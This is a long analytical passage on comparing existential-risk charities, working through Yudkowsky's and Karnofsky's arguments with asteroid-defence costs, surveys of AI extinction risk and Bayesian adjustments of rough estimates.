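A stricter comparison needs a little algebra. Suppose that project i costs C_i dollars in total and reduces existential risk by Δ_i, and that V is the value of the future it would save. A gift of c dollars to the project is then worth:

c × (Δ_i ÷ C_i) × V

The term in brackets is the rate. Project A is a better use of the money than project B if:

(Δ_A ÷ C_A) × V > (Δ_B ÷ C_B) × V

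V is on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels. If B's fundraiser persuades a donor that the future is a thousand times bigger than she thought, he has also made A a thousand times more valuable to her. He can win her over only by arguing about how much risk B removes or what B costs. The project with better odds is the better choice if its odds are higher by a larger factor than its cost is.

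V cancels only if the two projects have the same payoff, and their payoffs may differ slightly. A commenter under *Being Half-Rational* pointed out that a successful Friendly AI would also reduce the other existential risks. A world that escaped an asteroid would still face them. If those risks add up to 20 per cent, stopping the asteroid secures 0.8V, while an AI that dealt with all of them would secure V. The AI project's 25 per cent advantage matters little if the rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

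The project with better odds must also have room for more money. If a research group has already hired everyone it can usefully employ, the next dollar may achieve almost nothing, even if the average dollar achieves a lot. The group's good odds are then no reason to move money to it from work with tiny odds.

Accounting for harm can also change the comparison, because harm lowers Δ, and this tends to favour long shots. An effort with enough influence over a dangerous technology to have a 5 per cent chance of saving the world may well be able to do damage too, whereas an astronomer who looks for asteroids and finds none has done no harm.

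### A long shot that wins

The remaining condition is that the two options cost about the same, and they may not. For example, A might have a 5 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and cost $10 billion, while B has a one-in-a-million chance and costs $50,000.

A: 0.05 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 5 × 10^-12 per dollar

B: 0.000001 ÷ 50,000 = 2 × 10^-11 per dollar

B's odds are 50,000 times worse than A's, but B costs 200,000 times less, so a dollar given to B does four times as much good. The better choice depends on cost as well as odds. This result contradicts Yudkowsky's rule of thumb but fits his method, since he also recommends comparing projects by the probability of an OK outcome per dollar.

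The example is a weaker objection to the rule than it seems, because B can use only $50,000. A donor with $10 million should fund B in full and give the other $9.95 million to A. Giving the $50,000 to B cuts the risk by one in a million, while giving it to A would cut the risk by one in 4 million. If there are only a few dozen cheap long shots in the world, ignoring them loses almost nothing.

If there are tens of thousands of projects like B, it loses a lot, because about 50,000 of them would together have roughly A's 5 per cent chance for $2.5 billion instead of $10 billion, provided that their chances are independent. Yudkowsky seems open to combining projects in this way. When somebody asked him about asteroids in the comments on *Being Half-Rational*, he wrote that a very well-defined probability would tempt him to pool many similar risks and try to prevent them all together. A fund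 that did so could count as middling-odds work.

But someone would have to find those projects first. At A's rate, a one-in-a-million reduction costs $200,000, so B is the better buy only if its full cost stays below that. A grant-maker who spends $150,000 of staff time establishing that B's chance is one in a million rather than one in a billion has used up B's whole advantage. The same $150,000 spent on checking A would be negligible next to A's cost. For this reason, Yudkowsky's advice not to chase every 0.01 per cent chance makes sense even to someone who accepts the counterexample's arithmetic.

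### The price of asteroid defence

Suppose that the risk of an asteroid ending humanity is 10^-6 per century, which is the top of Lewis's range, and that $1 billion would remove all of it. The rate is:

10^-6 ÷ 10^9 = 10^-15 per dollar

A $5,000 gift to asteroid defence would then have a 1 in 200 billion chance of saving the world, or 10^-15 per dollar. The $10 billion programme's chance is 10^-12 per dollar, a thousand times higher. Asteroid defence would match that only if the whole job cost $1 million.

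The risk depends on how large an asteroid has to be to cause human extinction. A 2003 NASA study estimated that about 1,100 near-Earth objects are more than a kilometre across, and that one hits Earth about every half a million years. That is a 1 in 5,000 (2 × 10^-4) chance of an impact per century, 200 times the figure above. Landis, Johnson and Fast write in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that an impact of this size would have global catastrophic consequences. But a global catastrophe can leave many survivors, and the two figures agree if one in 200 such impacts would cause human extinction.

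The $1 billion is realistic for a modern programme. *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says* gives an estimate from the agency's asteroid manager that tracking most objects down to about 140 metres would cost $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years. Much of the current money goes to NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that could launch as early as autumn 2027, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for the telescope. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, and a congressional committee has proposed another $283.7 million for 2027, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

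Deflecting asteroids costs money too. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) lists yearly budget figures for DART, a mission to test whether a spacecraft can push an asteroid off course. They total about $314 million, although the figures for later years were projections.

The early searches were much cheaper. In 1992 NASA proposed a network of six new telescopes, at about $50 million for the equipment and $10 million to $15 million a year to run, but nobody built it. When Congress told NASA in 1998 to find 90 per cent of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years, the agency fixed up older, little-used telescopes. Landis and colleagues write that it reached the target at the end of 2010, about two years late. By December 2011 the figure was 93 per cent, according to ECN's *NASA catalogs thousands asteroids near Earth* (2011). Dreier found that the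 searches received less than $4 million a year for five years after 2005. If they cost $4 million every year from 1998 to 2010, the total was $52 million.

The $52 million search has prevented no impacts so far, and NASA reports that no known object larger than 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years. But nobody knew that in 1998, when the search might have found a large asteroid on its way, with time left to stop it. The table below assumes that people would have stopped it, which is generous, since finding an asteroid costs less than stopping one. The middle column of rates uses the 10^-6 risk, and the last column assumes that every kilometre-sized impact would end humanity.

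| What the money buys | Cost | Rate if the risk is 10^-6 | Rate if the risk is 2 × 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the first 90 per cent, 1998 to 2010 | $52 million | 1.7 × 10^-14 | 3.5 × 10^-12 |
| Removing the whole risk from scratch | $1 billion | 10^-15 | 2 × 10^-13 |
| Removing the last tenth of the risk | $1 billion | 10^-16 | 2 × 10^-14 |

On the first estimate of the risk, the $10 billion programme is nearly sixty times as cost-effective as even this cheap search, though the search still beats Cotra's last dollar. On the second estimate, the search beats both. It breaks even with the programme if about three in ten kilometre-sized impacts would end humanity. So a donor in 1998 who believed impacts were at least that dangerous could have chosen the asteroid search over a middling-odds programme without making an arithmetic mistake.

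A donor today is closer to the bottom row. Astronomers have found most of the large asteroids, and new money mainly pays to find smaller ones. NASA estimates that there are 25,000 objects of 140 metres or more, and fewer than half of them have been found. They are hard to find. *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, a report from the agency's inspector general, noted that the search budget had grown tenfold between 2009 and 2014, to $40 million a year, but NASA still thought it had identified only about 10 per cent of the objects this size. An impact by a 140-metre asteroid could be terrible without threatening the species. Someone who wants to protect cities may have good reason to pay for NEO Surveyor, but someone who counts only existential risk has much less reason to.

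A search can't remove all of the risk, because long-period comets pass near Earth too rarely for astronomers to list them in advance. *The Spaceguard Survey* estimates that one hits the planet about every million years.

So Yudkowsky was right about his own example, at least for money given now. Zhang's hypothetical project could tie with the $10 billion programme only because Zhang imagined removing a tenth of the asteroid risk for $100,000. At $1 billion to remove all of the risk, removing a tenth costs $100 million, a thousand times more than he imagined. The comparison assumes that the middling-odds programme achieves about 10^-12 per dollar.

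### Diminishing returns

The asteroid searches also show why a project's rate falls as people spend more on it. Astronomers found the large objects first, and finding them cost little. Research fields may work the same way, and when they do, a big enough funder should support both kinds of work.

In the earlier model, each doubling of spending beyond $10 million cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The next dollar therefore cuts the risk by about 0.0014 divided by the number of dollars already spent. This rate is 1.4 × 10^-12 after $1 billion and 1.4 × 10^-13 after $10 billion. A large foundation should fund the field until the rate drops to that of the next-best project, and then fund both.

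Project B, the $50,000 long shot, becomes the better buy once the field has received about $72 million. For the old asteroid search, at 1.7 × 10^-14, that point comes at about $83 billion, and for the $1 billion asteroid programme at $1.4 trillion. A sensible portfolio could therefore include a large middling-odds programme and some cheap long shots, but not an expensive long shot unless the money was practically unlimited.

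Someone giving $5,000 should give all of it to the project that reduces the probability of extinction most per dollar, because her gift is too small to change that rate. Investors spread their money to avoid losing everything at once. A donor who wants to reduce that probability has no such reason to split her gift, since dividing it equally between two projects achieves the average of their rates. If she can't tell which project is better, splitting the gift does as well on average as giving it all to one.

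Yudkowsky reasons similarly about effort. In *Being Half-Rational* he writes that if Friendly AI has a serious chance of saving the world, humanity should put a lot of effort into it, and that if nobody is doing so, "you should dump more effort than currently into it". How much others are doing matters if returns diminish, because the easiest gains in a neglected project are still available.

A commenter on the post asked him about an asteroid with a 10 per cent chance of hitting Earth. He replied that if it could wipe out humanity and nobody was doing anything about it, he would keep working on Friendly AI but would be "screaming pretty loudly about the asteroid on the side". Suppose a $10 billion mission could certainly deflect the asteroid. The rate would be 0.1 ÷ 10^10, or 10^-11 per dollar, ten times that of the other $10 billion programme. Donors should then pay for the mission first.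 He could consistently support that and keep working on AI, since his skills were more useful there and other people could build the rocket.

Asteroid defence can turn from tiny-odds work into middling-odds work as soon as a telescope finds an object that might hit Earth. In January 2025, astronomers estimated that a newly discovered asteroid, 2024 YR4, had a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. According to The Space Review, such odds are not that uncommon when astronomers have only limited data on a new object's orbit. The figure of 10^-6 describes the danger before anyone looks. Once astronomers do look, they find that nearly every asteroid is harmless, but very occasionally one might justify setting aside all other work.

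### Payoffs larger than the known universe

Yudkowsky limits his claim about the smorgasbord in *Pascal's Muggle* to "impacts no larger than the size of the known universe". He needs the limit because V cancels only when both projects protect the same future. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10^100) in some other universe. Work on asteroids or AI can't help those people, so the payoff counts only toward the stranger's offer and doesn't cancel. If the stranger can name any payoff, he can make up for any odds, and no middling-odds project has a payoff large enough to compete.

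He can't do this with a payoff that fits inside the known universe, which has about 10^80 atoms within range of our telescopes. Yudkowsky says he would put the probability that a random person has such powers at less than 1 in 10^18. Suppose the chance is exactly 1 in 10^18, and the stranger offers to save a future as big as ours for five dollars. Each dollar then buys a 2 × 10^-19 chance of saving that future, which is 5 million times worse than what a dollar buys in the $10 billion programme with better odds.

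The limit may be stricter than Yudkowsky needed. In the same post he imagines a physicist who discovers that dark energy would let our descendants create a googolplex of people. That payoff is far larger than the known universe could support, but humanity has to survive to reach it. Every project that prevents extinction therefore helps to protect it. The discovery makes V larger for both asteroid defence and AI safety, so V still cancels when we compare them. The problem arises with payoffs that humanity's survival does not help to secure, such as the stranger's.

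V must also be a definite number to cancel. Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a possibility halves its probability but triples its payoff. The contributions to expected value are then 3/2, 9/4, 27/8 and so on, and because they keep growing, their total has no limit. The mugger's arrow notation produces payoffs that grow much faster. If a donor includes such possibilities, the expected value of every gift is infinite or undefined, even for work with excellent odds. She can no longer rank two gifts by dividing one expected value by the other, and Yudkowsky's argument gives her no reason to refuse the mugger.

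## Are the better odds more than guesses?

The 1 in 100 chance that the $10 billion programme would prevent a catastrophe, which made it a better choice than asteroid defence, was an assumption in the example. For a real programme to have that chance, the catastrophe would need to be at least 1 per cent likely without it, and the programme would have to lower that risk by one percentage point. Thousands of people have estimated the risk from artificial intelligence, the usual example in this dispute, but evidence that anyone's work reduces it is much harder to find.

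### How large is the risk?

The biggest set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 answers were usable. In one question, respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, about half the respondents gave at least 10 per cent and a quarter at least 25 per cent.

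According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group asked four versions of the extinction question in 2023. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the result is robust, but it also means that a change of wording could move the median as much as it moved the following year. In 2024, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their even-odds date for being able to automate every occupation was 2098. This is odd, because the first would seem to imply the second.

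Some researchers refused to answer, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who thought many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When another team asked AI researchers open-ended questions about their concerns, only 3 per cent were most worried about existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about disinformation next year. But the odds people give when asked directly may not be settled beliefs.

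Results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, and their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about basic AI safety concepts. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), it also found that experts fall into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts may therefore be answering from quite different starting points, and a median between the two camps may describe the views of few of them.

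Forecasters try to do better by asking about concrete events with deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round that asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' answers as 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, and contrasts them with the 25 per cent chance of human extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The institute has also started AIRO, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, and Harford (2026) gives some of its figures in *The problem with P(doom)*. An older tournament, which *Announcing “Forecasting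 Existential Risks”* reports, ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI models, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |
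| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction, any cause | 2100 | 5%, about 3 points of it from AI | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Experts on various risks, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 6% | *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | 1% | *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* |

The experts' 2 per cent is for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of people by 2050. That includes extinction, so their estimate for extinction from AI by that date should be no higher. The researchers' 10 per cent has no deadline, and it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

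The differences matter for Yudkowsky's objection. To have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, a project has to remove a tenth of the risk if that risk is 10 per cent, and half if it is 2 per cent. If the superforecasters of 2022 were right and only extinction counts, the project would have to remove every threat to human survival.

None of these numbers comes from a tested method. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that people should ask for the evidence behind estimates of AI risk, just as they would if someone announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. The surveys do show that many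 informed people believe the risk is well above 1 per cent. If nobody has a valid method, critics' estimates of one in a million are unreliable too.

### Does the work reduce it?

Even if the risk from AI is 10 per cent, nobody has observed a project remove a tenth of it. Astronomers can count the asteroids they find, which makes it possible to put a price on the search. Cancer researchers can also point to results. A commenter on Thornley's story of the stranger and the coin wrote that breakthroughs every year reduce the burden of cancer, and thought it was harder in AI safety both to make a difference and to know whether you have made one.

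IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the broadest attempt to judge what countermeasures would do. In late 2025, MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and read one another's reasoning in between. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming cost-effective countermeasures, they put five above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

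This study counted a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths as a catastrophe. Both fall far short of extinction, so the results may not show that existential-risk donors have plenty of middling-odds work to fund. The five risks that stayed above 10 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and the centralisation of power, which are probably the ones that matter most to these donors. The experts were also judging measures that nobody had yet put in place on that scale. Their opinion is some evidence that the measures would work, but it is weaker evidence than a test would provide.

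The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also uses AI models to estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, and presents this as a way to study policies. It may become one, but a donor would still have to find out whether a particular charity can change the pace of AI. Harford sees an advantage in also forecasting smaller disasters, because we can observe them and may learn something from them about the larger ones. Similarly, if a safeguard visibly prevented small accidents, that would be some reason to expect it to help with large ones.

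Karnofsky observed that earlier claims of enormous cost-effectiveness had not been borne out. Kaas replied that if each of the efforts behind such claims had a 10 per cent chance of visible success, a few failures would be only moderate evidence against the estimates. Even if every estimate was right, five efforts in a row would fail 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5).

The remaining estimates are guesses, such as NunoSempere's that technical AI safety research has removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk. The bottom of his range is 1 in 10,000, the same odds that Yudkowsky said nobody should build a life around. The top is 1 in 50, which is well within the middling range.

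### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky discusses how donors should treat estimates this rough. He starts with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, although its average is lower.

He found a formula for this on a beer-rating site. It in effect adds ten reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula gives the new restaurant (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97 stars, and the old one (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210, or 4.70.

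Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses two bell curves instead. One is the donor's prior, meaning what she believed about the value of such gifts before she saw the estimate. The other represents the estimate and its likely error. The width of each curve is its standard deviation, and the square of that is its variance. Amodei, whom GiveWell had asked to work out the mathematics, showed that the best combined guess is an average of the two means in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

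adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Karnofsky's examples use a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the two curves count equally:

(0 ÷ 1 + 10 ÷ 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5

If the error has a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100, and the estimate hardly counts:

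(0 ÷ 1 + 10 ÷ 100) ÷ (1 + 1/100) = 0.1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.1

It can therefore be right to cut an estimate by 99 per cent even if it is unbiased, that is, as likely to be too low as too high.

He applies the same formula to Pascal's mugging. Suppose someone claims that an act has value X, and the claim is so rough that its error is also X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the mugger's offer becomes less attractive as he raises it.

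Besides Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky had other objections to taking every estimate at face value. If donors did so, he argued, charities would have no reason to be open about their work, and someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should instead give the $1,000 to medical research, on a wild guess that it would save two lives. He trusted these objections more than his formula. He also conceded that it is unclear where the prior should come from. It could be based on the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and nobody has any of these figures.

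### Kaas's reply

Kaas argued that the formula gives these results because its prior almost rules out charities as good as the estimated one. On a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10^22 times less likely than the mean. A donor who holds that prior and sees a reliable estimate of 10 should suspect that her prior was wrong. Settling on 5 makes little sense, since 5 is very unlikely under the prior and equally unlikely under the estimate.

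Karnofsky had written that his analysis could be extended to log-normal curves, in which, for example, a result ten times the typical value is as likely as one a tenth of it. Kaas replied that this changes the answer, because the average of a log-normal curve is higher than its median. The average is higher because a result ten times the typical value adds far more than a result a tenth of it takes away.

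Suppose a donor expects AI safety work to reduce risk about as much per dollar as the $1 billion asteroid programme, give or take a factor of ten. She then reads an estimate that it does a thousand times as much. Measured in factors of ten, her prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 3. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 3, Karnofsky's formula gives 3 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.3, and 10^0.3 is about 2. Her median guess is therefore that AI safety work is twice as good as asteroid defence. But its expected value is about 22 times that of asteroid defence, because there is a small chance that it is hundreds of times better.

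The log-normal prior weakens Karnofsky's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the estimate was any good. Before the donor read the estimate, her expected value was already about 14 times that of asteroid defence, purely because her prior was so wide. A narrower prior would have given a much smaller number. Kaas found it hard to say whether the mathematical point would be decisive in real choices.

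He tried another prior, in which very good charities are rare but not absurdly so. One charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, roughly what he supposed international aid to claim, and one in a million saves at least 100,000, the supposed claim for existential-risk work. Most of those million charities are obviously not trying to save so many lives, and the donor doesn't need to find the single best one. If she can narrow the field to a hundred candidates, a 1 in 100 chance of saving 100,000 lives is as good as saving 1,000 for certain. Kaas added that you still recognise a friend you run into in a foreign country, though the odds against meeting him there may have been billions to one.

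He also warned against counting the same doubt twice. If whoever made the estimate has already lowered it because most charities disappoint, a donor who lowers it again for that reason will be too pessimistic.

Karnofsky answered that Kaas had misunderstood the prior, which concerns how good an action is relative to other actions and so does not imply that any particular event, such as an AI catastrophe, is wildly improbable. He compared action A, with a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^30 lives, and action B, with a 50 per cent chance of saving one. By these figures, A saves 10^20 lives in expectation and B saves half a life. But the comparison could be wrong because A's chance is lower than it looks, because B does more good than it seems, or because of consequences that nobody listed. For example, a person saved by B might help others, with some small chance of an enormous effect. Karnofsky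 expected further arguments, including ones nobody had thought of yet, to mostly narrow the gap between A and B.

He also denied that a tiny prior is unreasonable in itself. If somebody promises to name a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, you must give some numbers a chance of 10^-100 or less, yet when he names one, you will probably believe him. As in Kaas's example of the friend abroad, evidence can overcome very long odds.

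Karnofsky's answer is strongest when the choice is between existential-risk work and mosquito nets. Nets may have good side effects that a calculation misses, which would narrow the gap between the two. Yudkowsky's objection is about two ways of protecting the same future, where the uncertainty is mainly in the two rates. A donor should adjust both rates, and adjust the rougher estimate more.

### Fermi's ten per cent

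Adjusting an estimate for doubt is safe only if the doubt has a better basis than the estimate. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky asks where Fermi got the "ten per cent" chance he gave Szilard's chain reaction. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but Yudkowsky knew of no physical reason to think one improbable. Existing knowledge suggested that one was possible, and physicists would have needed some new fact to rule it out.

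Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi was trying to sound like a solemn doubter and made the number up. He thinks Fermi would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's reply that ten per cent is not remote, and one in ten thousand if he had foreseen an answer to that. Yudkowsky admits that this may be unkind to a man famous for his estimates. He also recalls that about two years before Fermi oversaw the first nuclear pile, Fermi thought nuclear energy was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky concludes that sceptics can invent numbers as easily as enthusiasts can, and that people who refuse to multiply tiny probabilities by large payoffs should be sure the probabilities are tiny.

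The story is persuasive partly because we know how it ended. People don't retell the times a famous scientist dismissed an idea that then came to nothing. Yudkowsky fairly replies that Szilard and Rabi saw the logic beforehand. But his advice to take the physics at face value helps in judging whether a danger is possible. It helps much less in estimating a project's chance of success, because no established theory predicts whether a given research group will prevent the danger.

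It is easy to invent a small probability by listing everything that must go right. Suppose a safety project has to get through seven steps, such as making a discovery, publishing it and persuading a company to use it, and each has a 70 per cent chance. The chance that all seven succeed is 0.7^7, or about 8 per cent. If a critic splits the same process into ten steps and still gives each 70 per cent, the chance falls to under 3 per cent, though nothing about the project has changed. Yudkowsky complains that people who do this leave out other routes to success. With four independent routes, each as likely to succeed as the seven-step one, the chance that at least one works is about 29 per cent.

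Some estimates do leave out a necessary step. In the comments on his post, one reader multiplied four probabilities to put his own chance of revival after cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can restore them, at about 5 per cent. Another reader pointed out that he also had to die in a way that left his brain fit to preserve. The first reader accepted the correction, which for a young man might well halve the result. The remedy is to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, and to look as hard for other routes to the outcome as for missing steps. People have barely begun to do this for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four components, and it appears that nobody had ever asked experts to estimate them.

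### Picking the best of many guesses

Yudkowsky tells donors to pass over tiny chances and look for larger ones. This advice exposes them to the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be overrated even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten projects are equally good, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be zero or twice the true value. The estimates are right on average, but a donor who picks the project with the highest estimate will pick one that looks twice as good as it is, unless all ten estimates are zero, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

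The curse can arise even when a donor makes no explicit calculations. Coverage Critic (2019) describes a donor who compares several groups by how she feels about them, and notes that this also involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. It connects the problem with Karnofsky's adjustment and with a similar proposal by Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI.

If all the estimates are equally rough and the donor has the same prior for each project, the adjustment lowers the high estimates but doesn't change their order. It can change the order when some estimates are much rougher than others. If a list includes asteroid searches and a hundred speculative research projects, a speculative project will probably rank first, and this may be more because its odds were overestimated than because they are good.

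### Work that raises the risk

Errors can also hide harm. Suppose a project has a 2 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1.5 per cent chance of causing one. The net reduction in risk is:

2% − 1.5% = 0.5%, or 1 in 200

The net figure is below 1 per cent, although a fundraiser who quotes the 2 per cent can call this middling-odds work. A small error in the estimates could also erase or reverse the benefit. If the chance of harm is really 2 per cent, the project achieves nothing, and if it is 2.5 per cent, the project raises the risk of catastrophe by as much as it was supposed to lower it. The donor would need to know both numbers to within a fraction of a percentage point, but NunoSempere's range for the whole field of AI safety research spans a factor of 200.

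This is plausible. A commenter told Thornley that most people in AI safety seem to believe that some respected work raises the risk, but disagree about which. Karnofsky thought MIRI's own approach was unnecessarily dangerous. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which over half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Anyone who agrees with these researchers has reason to worry about safety research that also makes AI more useful, since companies might then build it faster.

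Kaas had limited his defence to competent efforts whose effects were mostly good. For the rest, he passed on a suggestion from Carl Shulman, who had given him feedback on the post. The suggestion was to multiply two uncertain numbers, one for the direction of the effect, which may be negative, and one for its scale, which is always positive and occasionally huge. If the donor has no idea of the direction, and so treats harm and good as equally likely at any scale, the average effect is zero however large the stakes.

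### Small, or merely made up?

The reader of Lewis's post who wanted to judge probabilities by the evidence for them proposed that a small probability is not Pascalian if it is "not ridiculously tiny" or if it rests on robust evidence. He used an election to argue for the second condition. If the number of people affected grows and the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks in proportion, voting stays just as worthwhile, however large the election. He would also accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction through a new asteroid search if good statistical models supported it. But a made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

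The rule fits Karnofsky's adjustment, as the reader pointed out, because an estimate with a huge error loses nearly all its value. Lewis shared the intuition but preferred to include the doubt in the estimate itself. He wrote that someone who finds AI risk outlandish may cut the estimate by orders of magnitude, but should then take the result at face value. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* finds that procedure unsatisfactory and argues that people should hesitate more over an action when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it, even if the final probability is the same.

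Lewis's approach seems better for this purpose. New dangers have no track record, so anyone who followed a rule of dismissing poorly grounded probabilities would dismiss every new danger until it was too late. Yudkowsky tests such rules by asking whether following them would ruin a planet that really was in danger, and following this one would. He imagines Szilard persuading himself that chain reactions were not possible and working on better refrigerators instead.

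Including the doubt in the estimate also shows how much doubt it takes to make the probability tiny. Suppose someone claims a 1 per cent project probability, and the donor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the reasoning is worthless and the true figure is zero. She is left with 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000, which is no longer middling-odds work and is about the level at which Yudkowsky says he is usually happy to ignore a one-off chance. To get down to one in a million, she would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that the reasoning was worthless, which is very confident for a subject where nobody has a tested method.

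She needs less confidence in the estimate to prefer the $10 billion programme to asteroid defence, because the programme looked a thousand times better per dollar. If the programme would simply do nothing were the estimate wrong, she should prefer it as long as she gives the estimate more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the programme could do harm, even a small chance of that may be enough to make asteroid defence the better choice.

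## Does the case need an enormous payoff?

A donor choosing between the $10 billion programme and asteroid defence can ignore the size of the future, because both would protect the same one. If her alternative is mosquito nets, she has to decide how many lives would be lost in a catastrophe. Some people make that number so large that it outweighs any doubt about the programme. Yudkowsky's second reason for rejecting the argument from tiny probabilities is that people who argue this way have stopped responding to evidence.

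### How a large payoff makes evidence irrelevant

Suppose nets save a life for $5,000, so that $10 billion spent on them would save 2 million people. The programme does more good than nets if its project probability, multiplied by the number of lives at stake, comes to more than 2 million. The break-even probability depends on which lives the donor counts:

| Lives at stake | Project probability at which nets do equally well |
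|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone alive now) | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10^16 (Bostrom's cautious figure) | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10^52 (his figure with space travel and computer minds) | 1 in 5 × 10^45 |

Suppose the programme's staff claim a 1 in 100 chance of success, and an audit finds that the chance is one in a million. A donor who counts only people alive now should switch to nets, but one who counts 10^16 lives should keep funding the programme, even though the staff overstated its chances by a factor of ten thousand. A donor who counts 10^52 lives would keep funding it after almost any audit.

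She may still be right to carry on, because the programme beats nets if 10^16 lives are at stake and the chance is one in a million. But if the programme were nearly worthless, she would have no way of finding out, because no audit could show whether the chance was one in 10^20 or one in 10^50. Yudkowsky made this complaint only "with (1) established", where (1) is his claim that work with better odds exists. If it does, she has given up the ability to notice a mistake without gaining anything in return.

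A critic in the same 2013 thread described how this could go wrong. Someone announces a 50 per cent chance that 10^30 people will die unless he gets a lot of money. The audience doesn't believe the 50 per cent but pays anyway, because 10^30 multiplied by whatever probability they do accept is still enormous. Another comment imagined meeting a mugger who proves his powers by making glowing text appear in the air, after the money has already gone to an earlier mugger who had no evidence.

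### When "even 1 per cent would be enough" is honest

Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent may say that even 1 per cent would be enough, to avoid a pointless dispute over whether it is 10 or 5. The 1 per cent is a lower bound, and evidence that the true risk was below it would defeat the argument.

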